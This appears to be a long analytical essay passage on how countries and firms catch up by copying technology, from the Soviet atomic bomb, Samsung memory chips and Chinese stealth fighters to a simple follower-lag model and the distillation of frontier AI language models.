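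Former intelligence officers have claimed more of the credit for the bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. Khariton had run the weapons laboratory, so both sides had reputations to defend. Holloway takes a middle view, that the intelligence was very important and that Soviet physicists could use it because they were already so advanced.

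Secrecy helped keep Soviet laboratories doing much of the bomb research themselves, whereas in East Germany spying tended to crowd out research. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the stolen documents, so he suggested promising lines of work at meetings and they did the research. Soviet scientists went on to develop the hydrogen bomb independently, according to Carnegie Quarterly.

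Bomb designs also went out of date more slowly than computer designs. A bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, while IBM kept bringing out better machines.

### Samsung and the moving target

Memory chips were as hard a target as computers. By the time East Germany presented samples of its one-megabit chip in 1988, Samsung's share of the world memory chip market had grown from almost nothing in 1984 to 5.6 percent.

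Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, took the company into memory chips in 1983. He believed that if Samsung spent its time and money on basic research, the gap with the United States and Japan would widen, so he bought what technology he could. According to SEAJ Journal (2014), a Japanese trade publication, Samsung licensed designs for 64K and 256K chips from the American firm Micron, and production technology from the Japanese firm Sharp. (A 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits.) It also recruited Korean engineers who had trained and worked in the United States. Its first 64K chip went on sale in 1984, about five years after American and Japanese firms had developed theirs.

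Few people in the Korean government expected Samsung to succeed in chips. A state research institute advised that a chipmaking country needed more than 100 million people, an income of over $10,000 per head and a home market for at least half its chips. In East Asia, only Japan qualified. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) recounts this advice and explains how Samsung proved it wrong.

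Shin's explanation starts with Japan, which had faced the same problem a decade earlier. A new generation of memory chips appears every three or four years, so a follower that needs three years to copy a chip will finish at about the time the leader replaces it. Japanese firms had nearly matched the American 1K chip when the Americans brought out a 4K one, and the same thing happened with 4K and 16K. In the late 1970s they instead developed the 16K and 64K generations at the same time. They had a 64K chip in 1979, almost as soon as the Americans.

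Japanese chipmakers also put most of their research into manufacturing. In 1980 the American computer company Hewlett-Packard compared 16K DRAM memory chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. Chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as chips from the worst Japanese one. The Japanese chips were cheaper too, and most American firms, including Intel, left the DRAM business.

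Samsung then did the same thing to Japan. It developed the 4-megabit and 16-megabit generations of memory chips almost together. Toshiba had a 16-megabit sample slightly earlier, in 1989, that ran much faster than Samsung's, but in 1991 Samsung became the first company to mass-produce the chip. Its designers and production engineers worked together on one site throughout development, so they found many manufacturing problems early. The Soviet computer industry, by contrast, had kept design institutes and factories apart.

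By then Samsung also had to make choices without a clear leader to copy. Chips had become so dense that the memory cells no longer fitted on a flat surface. Manufacturers could dig trenches for them or stack them upwards, and the leading firms were evenly divided. Samsung chose stacking. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest producers, chose trenches, but their yields fell and they had to switch partway through.

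Samsung also bet on larger wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. An eight-inch production line cost 1.4 times as much as a six-inch one and produced 1.8 times as much, so each unit of output needed about 22 percent less investment. Equipment makers were short of orders and gave Samsung discounts, which raised the saving to about a third. Only IBM had already switched to eight-inch wafers. In 1992, when these lines came into production, Samsung became the largest maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. A year later it led in memory chips overall.

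Between 1987 and 1992, Samsung's chip division spent about 40 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment, roughly twice the industry average. The division could keep spending through bad years because it belonged to a group with many other businesses.

Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan effectively set a minimum price for DRAM, just when Japanese producers might have cut prices to drive the Koreans out. The state may also deserve some credit. ETRI, Korea's government electronics laboratory, lists a joint research programme that began in October 1986 and successes with the 4M chip in 1989, the 16M chip in 1991 and the world's first 64M chip in 1992. But ETRI has an interest in claiming credit, and Shin gives most of it to the companies.

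Samsung's independence was limited. In 1989 Korea still imported 97 percent of its chip-making equipment and 90 percent of its raw materials. According to Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry*, memory made up 85 percent of Korean chip production in 1993 but under 28 percent of world demand, and Korean firms had little presence in processors and other designs. Samsung could become the best in the world at one product because American and Japanese firms were willing to sell it nearly everything else, whereas East Germany was trying to make the same product under an embargo.

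The next follower could not easily repeat Samsung's success. In the 1990s Samsung spent almost five times as much on DRAM as the average of its four main Japanese rivals, and nobody displaced it for the next two decades. Hynix, a Korean competitor, recovered in the 2000s partly because a senior Samsung engineer joined it in 2001 and brought Samsung's production methods with him.

### China's high-speed trains

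China entered high-speed rail by buying foreign trains and technology. In 2004 the railways ministry asked foreign manufacturers to bid for train orders on condition that they worked with Chinese factories and transferred technology. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada won contracts, and Siemens of Germany followed in 2005. Some trains arrived complete and others as kits, and Chinese factories built the rest. In 2010 China introduced the CRH380A, which it had developed from Kawasaki's train. In 2017 it introduced the Fuxing, which is built to China's own technical standard and carries passengers at 350 kilometres an hour.

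China took about 13 years to go from foreign train designs to its own. Kawasaki's executives complained that the earlier Chinese models were mostly Kawasaki technology with small changes, and nobody has a good measure of how much was new. The Chinese engineers had advantages that Soviet computer designers lacked. The sellers taught them, because the ministry was offering some of the largest orders in the world and could make suppliers compete for them. Trains also change slowly, so a good design from 2005 was still good several years later, when the Chinese factories had mastered it.

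### Has copying become harder?

These successes may reflect technologies that were easier to copy, or a time when copying was easier. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that spying and globalisation no longer offset the difficulty of copying them. They compare Germany's response to a British battleship before the First World War with China's attempt to match an American stealth fighter.

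Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over a decade. Its naval chief had obstructed research on turbines, the new type of engine, and its shipyards had kept working on old designs although they had known about the new concept since 1903. Yet Germany caught up in three to five years. The German steelmaker Krupp made six-inch armour that was about as good as eight-inch British plate, and German range-finding equipment was soon at least as accurate as Britain's.

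China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russia taught its workers to assemble modern fighters. China put the J-20 into service in 2017, about 20 years after starting work. The American F-22 had also taken about 20 years, so by this measure copying saved China no time. Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22.

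They also estimate that it saved little money. They put the price of the J-20 at $100–120 million and the F-22 at about $143 million, and describe the saving as 14 to 20 percent. Those prices work out to a saving of 16 to 30 percent, which is still modest for a country with so much stolen information.

Complexity matters so much because any two parts of a machine may interfere with each other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. A fighter plane of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. With 300 parts there are about 45,000 possible pairs, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. They find many of them only through testing, and a blueprint leaves out the failed attempts that explain the final design.

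The knowledge is also spread across more people than before. An inventor around 1900 might understand a whole machine and could take that understanding abroad. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, America's newer stealth fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a small part of what they collectively knew. Even the original makers can lose such knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left.

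Jet engines are the best example of the problem. Mauro Gilli told Gady of The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, that an engine can be wrecked by mistakes such as impurities in the metal of a turbine blade or slight variations in the diameter of cooling holes. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s. At one point, according to Gilli and Gilli, the engines in its copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for those in the original.

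Japan bought British warships, studied them and by 1913 had built battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's. But in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was one of the world's most advanced economies, it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16 with American cooperation, and the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much. Japan built only about a hundred F-2s, which explains some of the cost but not the disappointing performance.

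### Objections to the comparison

Gilli and Gilli had criticised other scholars for assuming that weapons are easy to copy. One of those scholars, Michael Horowitz, had written that it was not difficult to copy specific technologies. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019), which also includes Gilli and Gilli's answer. In The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley objected to Gilli and Gilli's choice of cases. He pointed out that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research, and that Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain did. He suggested that precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern equivalent, since they also combine existing parts, and China has mastered them much better than stealth.

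The battleship and the stealth fighter differ in complexity, but also in how new the underlying science was. Germany and China also had different industrial bases. Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies. When China began the J-20, its factories mainly had experience with Soviet aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s. China might have been slow because it started further back, rather than because the stealth fighter was more complex.

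Farley also noted that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, where a few badly tightened screws can expose an aircraft to detection. They added that stealth had spread remarkably slowly, given that a Soviet physicist had published its basic theory in 1962. Mauro Gilli told Gady that imitation had become much harder and that political will and money could not replace experience, but neither he nor his coauthor claimed that imitation had become impossible.

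China's lag in fighter aircraft shrank by more than half even as the aircraft became much more complex, so complexity alone doesn't determine how far behind a country falls. The J-10, China's first domestically designed fighter of the generation before the J-20, entered service in 2006, 27 years after the comparable F-16. The J-20 followed the F-22 by only 12 years, according to *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021). These dates don't measure the quality of the aircraft, but they suggest that China's ability to absorb foreign technology was growing faster than the difficulty of the task. China learned partly by building the earlier aircraft. *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a study from the US National Defense University, describes how it combined joint production, reverse engineering and foreign design help, including Israeli assistance with the J-10.

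### Chinese fighters since the forecast

China has built more than 300 J-20 stealth fighters and makes 100 to 120 a year, according to *What China’s 300 J-20 Stealth Fighters Cannot Do*, a commentary on the defence news site 19FortyFive. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, after building fewer than 200. China has also introduced a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and a two-seat version of the J-20, and it is flying an experimental aircraft known as the J-36.

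Its engines have improved too. In November 2018, three of the four J-20s at China's main air show used Russian engines, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable. At the next show, in 2021, the J-20s flew with Chinese WS-10 engines. The more powerful WS-15, which China intended for the J-20 from the start, has taken longer. A J-20 reportedly first flew with two of them in 2023.

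Gilli and Gilli were therefore too pessimistic about the near future of Chinese engines, but right that there was no shortcut. China needed roughly four decades and many billions of dollars to get this far. Whether the J-20 can match the F-22 in combat remains unknown. Commentators at 19FortyFive, working from photographs and other public information, still doubt that the systems inside the aircraft are as good as its stealthy shape suggests. The production line shows that China can make the aircraft in quantity, which is more than the Soviet computer industry managed, but outsiders cannot judge from it how well the radar and software work.

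American fighters also advanced less than they might have. After 2011, China was catching up with the F-22, which was no longer in production, although the United States kept building large numbers of F-35s.

### What the successful copiers had in common

| Case | Did the target move? | Did research at home grow? | Did buyers or tests punish poor quality? | Did manufacturing catch up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
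| German battleships, from 1906 | Yes, but over years | Yes, after a late start | Yes: a navy preparing to fight Britain | Yes | Roughly level in 3–5 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1942–49 | Little | Yes, enormously | Yes: the bomb had to explode | Enough for a small arsenal | 4 years behind, then its own designs |
| Soviet-bloc computers, from 1969 | Yes | Some, but much of it followed IBM | Rarely: customers had no choice | No | Still 7–8 years behind a generation later |
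| Samsung memory chips, 1983–93 | Yes, every 3–4 years | Yes | Yes: exports took about 90 percent of Korean chips | Yes | World leader in 10 years |
| Chinese high-speed trains, 2004–17 | Slowly | Yes | Yes: daily service at high speed | Yes | Its own design in about 13 years |
| Chinese stealth fighters, from the late 1990s | Partly | Yes | Partly: no combat test | Airframes yes, engines late | In service 12 years after the F-22, quality disputed |

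Domestic research grew in every successful case, but it was not enough by itself. The Soviet Union had talented computer designers both before and after it decided to follow IBM. Samsung also had customers who could buy from Toshiba instead, which the Soviet Ryad factories did not. Samsung lost orders when its chips were bad, and large export orders gave its engineers the volume they needed to find and fix faults. The Soviet bomb project had no such customers, but a test explosion would show whether the bomb worked. Even after the 1949 explosion, Beria worried that his scientists might be fooling him, and he asked a physicist who had watched an American test whether it looked the same.

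Copying is more likely to lead to independence when the technology changes slowly, as the bomb and the trains both suggest. Slow change is not essential, though, since Samsung overtook its rivals in a field that changed every few years. It did so by starting work on the next generation before finishing the current one, which required engineers who could design without an original to copy.

Manufacturing quality matches the results most closely, partly because a chip maker with the best yields in the world has by definition already caught up in the way that counts most. Access to foreign equipment is a large part of how Samsung got there. The table has no column for access, but access may explain as much as any of the factors listed. Korea and China's railways could buy machines and training from competing foreign suppliers, while the Soviet bloc faced an embargo. China's fighter industry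 had no open American help, but it could use Russian engines while it developed its own.

Six cases are too few to separate all these influences. Historians and economists also tend to study famous successes and failures, so it is easy to overlook companies that licensed a chip, hired good engineers, exported their products and still went bankrupt. If there were many such companies, Samsung's methods would look more like requirements for competing than a reliable way to succeed. The comparison between Soviet bombs and Soviet computers is more reliable because it holds the country and its political system constant. But the bomb also had higher priority than computers for the country's money and people.

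## Why does copying take research of one's own?

Domestic research grew in every successful case of copying, from the Soviet bomb to Samsung's memory chips. That alone proves little, because industrialising countries tend to do more research anyway. But economists and sociologists have found reasons why copying should depend on research, and a few have measured how much a copier saves.

### The advantage of backwardness

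In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) called Marx's claim that an advanced industrial country shows a less developed one its own future a half-truth. Germany did follow England's path in the later nineteenth century, but countries that industrialised late often did so at a different speed and in a different way. Gerschenkron's explanation for their speed is known as the advantage of backwardness. The pioneers had to invent their machines, but a latecomer can borrow from a large backlog of machines that already work, and the further behind it is, the more it can borrow.

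Gerschenkron did not expect the gap to close by itself, because backward countries are short of the capital, skills and technical ability they need to use what they borrow. Latecomers had to find substitutes for these, and the state often provided them (Fishlow, 2003, *Alexander Gerschenkron*). China's railways ministry did something similar when it made foreign trainmakers teach Chinese factories in return for orders.

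Economists still start from this idea. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, assume that firms behind the frontier can adopt its techniques rapidly, then ask why so many don't. The obstacles include distorted institutions, frontier technologies that don't suit local firms, and low absorptive capacity, which they trace to weak education, poor management and barriers to adoption.

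### Research as a way to learn

Cohen and Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. Students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier, and in one experiment students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners.

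A firm's research produces new knowledge and keeps its staff able to understand research done elsewhere. A firm that closes its laboratory and plans to rely on its rivals' discoveries will gradually lose the ability to understand those discoveries.

Cohen and Levinthal think that hiring experts as they are needed works only up to a point. New staff need time to learn a firm's machines, routines and problems, and much of that knowledge is tacit.

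A firm that stops investing in research can also get locked out of a fast-moving field. It can no longer tell which developments matter, so it sees little reason to start again, and catching up meanwhile gets more expensive.

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal looked for signs of it in research budgets. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to use. Basic science should be harder for a firm to use than applied science, because university researchers rarely have the firm's products in mind. Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with US government data on 1,719 business units in 318 firms, covering 1975 to 1977. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences were to progress in their industry.

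The results mostly fitted the prediction. In one version of the estimates, an extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending about 0.19 percentage points higher as a share of sales, while an extra point for an applied science was associated with slightly lower spending. Knowledge from universities was also associated with more research than knowledge from equipment suppliers, which arrives nearly ready to use.

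In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more research in industries where knowledge leaked more easily. Economists had usually expected the opposite, since a firm gains less from a discovery that its rivals can share. The finding makes sense if firms needed their own research to use what leaked from others, but the evidence is indirect because it measures spending, not learning. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, since it went with about as much research as some of the basic ones. Cohen and Levinthal attribute this to the field's rapid progress, which takes more researchers to keep up with.

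Under their theory, a firm doesn't need to do research to absorb knowledge that anyone can use without special expertise. This exception matters for anything digital. Soviet copying of IBM software came close to it, since a novice could duplicate a program, but writing a new program still took people who understood the previous one.

### What the laser papers left out

Even experts may fail to copy a device from a written description. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new and unusually powerful kind of gas laser. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. Its scientists then published papers, spoke at conferences and received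 visitors from all over the world.

In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists. He later interviewed the North American scientists they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. His 1985 book, *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, adds that nobody succeeded with the help of a middleman who had not built the laser personally.

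Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. A third filed them roughly to shape and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. But another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and could not get it to run.

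Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without help. A French and a British laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

A later case shows how long a missing skill can hold others back. Around 1980, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an unusually long time. The crystals' "quality factor", which is higher when vibrations die away more slowly, reached up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow tried to match this, but no laboratory outside Moscow got above about 50 million until 1999. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge.

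In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still couldn't reproduce the result. The Russian returned the next summer, and after another week they measured a value above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The visitor taught the Glasgow physicists things that sound minor. He kept making tiny adjustments for days after they would have accepted a result. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread, and he saved time by pumping less air out of the chamber during trial runs. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but readers could easily have thought the drawing was simplified. Distrust also caused some of the delay. Western scientists did not know whether to believe the Russian figures, and the Russians had suggested that their crystals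 might have been specially made for the military.

Tacit knowledge often becomes easier to pass on as a science develops. People learn to describe what they once did without noticing, more of them pick up the skill, and eventually a firm may sell a machine that does the job. A follower that waits can therefore copy more easily, but it will be copying older technology. Large projects are harder to copy because the knowledge is spread among thousands of engineers, as Gilli and Gilli argued about stealth fighters.

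### What imitation costs

Copying can take skill and still cost less than inventing. The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first measurements of imitation's cost and speed in 1981. They studied 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Other firms had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long.

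These costs cover everything from research to building a factory and preparing the launch. An imitator has to pay for a factory no matter how much it learns from the original. The imitation time is counted from when the imitator starts work, so it can differ from the lag behind the inventor. If a product took its inventor three years and a rival started work the day it went on sale, the rival would be ready about two years later. By then the inventor might be most of the way through developing its next product, as Japanese chip makers found with their early memory chips.

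Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the original cost. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield found that the innovators of these products often had superior know-how, built up by making related products, that their patents did not disclose.

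Patents often failed to stop imitators. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent overall, about 30 percent for prescription drugs, and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

The study covers only legal imitation, so a thief might have saved more. But it draws on major firms already in these industries. A firm with no researchers or factories would probably have paid more than 65 percent, if it could have imitated the product at all.

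Japanese firms were especially good at using outside technology. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) matched 30 Japanese firms with 30 American firms of similar size in the same industries and asked each how much time and money it had spent on new products between 1975 and 1985. When the Japanese firms started from technology developed outside the firm, they took about 25 percent less time and spent about 50 percent less money than when they started from their own. The American firms saved very little by using outside technology. When firms used their own technology, time and cost did not differ significantly between the two countries.

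The Japanese firms spent heavily on making outside technology work. In a larger sample of 50 matched pairs, they put 44 percent of the cost of a new product into tooling, equipment and factories, compared with 23 percent for the Americans. They also devoted about two-thirds of their research to production processes, while the American firms devoted about two-thirds of theirs to products. Japanese manufacturers as a whole raised their research spending from 1.3 percent of sales in 1970 to 2.7 percent in 1986. American manufacturers spent 2.8 percent in 1985, so by the mid-1980s the better imitators were doing almost as much research for their size as the firms they imitated. Some of the outside technology may have come from other Japanese firms, so these figures don't measure the copying of foreign technology alone.

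### A simple model of a follower

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) models the advantage of backwardness mathematically to explain the value of education. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier, perhaps because they could tell good ideas from bad ones without waiting to see their neighbours' results. In the model, the technology people use improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best technology available, and education raises that rate.

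Two changes turn this into a model of a country following a leader. The leader's level replaces the best available technology, and an extra term stands for the follower's own research, which Nelson and Phelps did not include:

dT/dt = gT

dA/dt = c(T − A) + rA

T is the leader's level of technology, which grows at the rate g. A is the follower's level, and c is the speed of copying. The term c(T − A) shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. The last term, rA, is the growth the follower gets from its own research.

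The ratio of the follower's level to the leader's, A/T, changes at the rate c − (c + g − r)(A/T). When r is below g, the ratio settles where that expression equals zero:

A/T = c / (c + g − r)

To express this as a lag, suppose the leader passed the follower's present level L years ago. The leader's level has since grown from A to T at rate g, so L = ln(T/A)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm.

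Suppose g is 1 per year, so the leader's level multiplies by about 2.7 every year, and c is 2 per year. These values are illustrative, not estimates for AI, where analysts measure the lag directly. The table also shows what happens if the leader cuts copying by 90 percent, to c = 0.2.

| Follower's own research | A/T with fast copying (c = 2) | Lag with fast copying | A/T with slow copying (c = 0.2) | Lag with slow copying |
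|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 0.67 | 4.9 months | 0.17 | 21.5 months |
| Half the leader's rate (r = 0.5) | 0.80 | 2.7 months | 0.29 | 15.0 months |
| Nine-tenths of the leader's rate (r = 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.6 months | 0.67 | 4.9 months |

A pure copier can stay quite close to the leader as long as copying is fast. When copying becomes difficult, it falls almost 17 months further behind, while the follower with the strongest research loses only about four months. That follower ends up exactly as close to the leader as a pure copier who can copy ten times as fast. But it still needs to copy something, because if its own research advances more slowly than the leader (r below g), its lag would grow for ever without copying.

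A cut in copying sets a follower back gradually. A follower with r = 0.5 starts 2.7 months behind. It is about 7 months behind one year after the cut and about 11 months behind after two years, and the gap approaches 15 months. Judging the restriction after only one year would therefore underestimate its effect.

Faster copying reduces the follower's lag, but copying alone never lets it overtake the leader. If the follower drew level, T − A would be zero and it would have nothing left to copy. It would then grow only at the rate of its own research, r, and would fall behind again if r were below the leader's rate, g. It can pass the leader only if r is greater than g.

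A leader that stops improving gradually loses its advantage. A pure copier then halves the remaining gap about every four months with c = 2, or about every three and a half years with c = 0.2, but it never fully catches up. A follower that also does some research of its own does pass the halted leader, in a little under four months with c = 2 and r = 0.5. In Nelson and Phelps's version, the gap also approaches zero if the best available technology stops improving.

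### What the model leaves out

Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and this one has further problems. It treats copying and research as independent, but if Cohen and Levinthal are right, research also raises c, the speed of copying. Suppose the follower with c = 2 and r = 0.5 closes its laboratories, and c falls to 1 because its engineers understand less of what they see. Its lag grows to 8.3 months, compared with 4.9 months if c had stayed at 2.

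Copying can also raise or lower r. It seems to have crowded out some research in East Germany, but it guided research on the Soviet bomb, and cheap copying leaves a follower more money for its own work.

Copying could also narrow the gap by slowing the leader down, if cheap imitation by rivals gives firms much less reason to invent. Firms told Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, that without patent protection they would not have introduced about half of the patented products in the study. Most of those were drugs, and in the other industries the share was below a quarter.

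The model has no minimum delay either, so a large enough c can make the lag as short as one likes. In practice, a follower also needs time to train its AI model, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example. Nelson and Phelps had another model in which new technology arrives after a fixed delay, which is shorter for better-educated managers. They suggested combining it with the one used here.

The hardest problem for AI is that capability has no natural unit. The model subtracts A from T as if both were quantities like tonnes of steel, but nobody has an agreed way to say that one AI system is twice as capable as another. One could just as well assume that copying depends on the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower:

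(1/A) dA/dt = c ln(T/A) + r

The steady lag is then (g − r)/(cg). A pure copier is 6 months behind when copying is fast and 60 months behind when it is slow, compared with 4.9 and 21.5 months in the first version. In both versions, copying alone never overtakes the leader, and research helps most when copying is slow. The change of scale raises the extra lag that the restriction causes a pure copier from about 17 months to 54, and no experiment on AI has settled which scale is right.

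## How much of a frontier AI model can be copied?

A country that only copies can stay close to the leader if it copies fast enough. In AI, how fast it can copy depends on what it can get. Anyone with an account can collect a frontier model's answers. A thief might get the model's weights, or internal documents that explain how the developer trained it. A strong laboratory may need neither if it learns that a new method works and can work out the details itself.

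### Two meanings of distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before choosing each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the original sense of distillation, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent, "Sydney" 6 percent and "banana" almost nothing. The student then also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible wrong answer than "banana".

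Today most people use the word for something simpler, which is training a student on text that the teacher wrote. Nathan Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture by a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, compares the two mathematically. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. If q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k and p(k) is the student's, the loss at each token is:

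original distillation: −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the whole vocabulary

training on text: −log p(w), where w is the token the teacher actually wrote

Training a model to match another model's probabilities uses tens of thousands of numbers per token, while training it on the other model's text uses one. But *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that commercial services don't show customers the full set of probabilities, so a rival who copies a closed model has to train on its text. Matching probabilities also normally requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which is usually true only within one company's family of models.

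The original method is therefore mostly available to developers who copy their own models, and it can be very efficient. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba used it to train small versions of its Qwen3 model, with better results than reinforcement learning and in about a tenth of the computing time. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one score for a whole attempt, while a teacher model's probabilities give it feedback on every token.

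A student that learns only from finished text also copes badly with its own mistakes, because it practises continuing the teacher's sentences but later has to continue its own. Each mistake takes it further from its training text and makes the next one more likely. Lambert borrows an analysis from research on imitation learning, as an analogy for language models rather than a proof. In that analysis, the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task, but if the teacher corrects the student's own writing as it goes, the error grows only in proportion to the length. This suggests that copied text is weakest for long tasks, which AI agents now do.

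### From prompts to a finished student

To distil another model, a follower first chooses prompts, then collects that model's answers, with reasoning traces if it can get them. It may filter the answers before using them for supervised fine-tuning, and it usually finishes with reinforcement learning.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on the steps leading up to fine-tuning. In most of them, they fine-tuned the same student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) They tested each fine-tuned student on mathematics, programming and science.

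The choice of questions mattered most. The student averaged 38.8 percent with the best of 27 sources of programming questions and 21.6 percent with the worst. One or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 16. Choosing harder questions rather than random ones added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in programming. Collecting up to 16 different answers to the same question was an easy way to get more data. Surprisingly, throwing out answers that seemed wrong did not help significantly.

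The team used what it had learned to build a set of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on them scored an average of 12.4 points higher across 12 tests than a model of the same size that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1 model. DeepSeek had the original teacher and plenty of expertise, so the result shows how much a student's performance depends on skill in choosing the data.

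Reinforcement learning can add a lot after fine-tuning. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained agents that use a computer to fix software and do similar jobs. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried several combinations of training:

| Training | Software repairs completed | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.3% | 2.7% |
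| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's examples only | 24.3% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 21.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing here, because a model that nearly always fails has few successes to learn from. The teacher's examples made the student good enough to learn by trial and error. The team tried this only with a small model, and larger ones can often start reinforcement learning without such examples.

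### Why early copies disappointed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the first careful study of copying a chatbot, found that the copies mostly imitated ChatGPT's style. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Around 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

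On tests of factual knowledge and programming, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More training data didn't help. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and neat structure, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors. Copying a narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in a test of Wikipedia facts, one copy came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

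Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better starting model would help more than further imitation. They also thought that broad copying might work with an enormous and more varied set of examples. Later developers had both the better models and the examples, along with reasoning traces, which show a student model how to reach an answer.

### What DeepSeek's students kept

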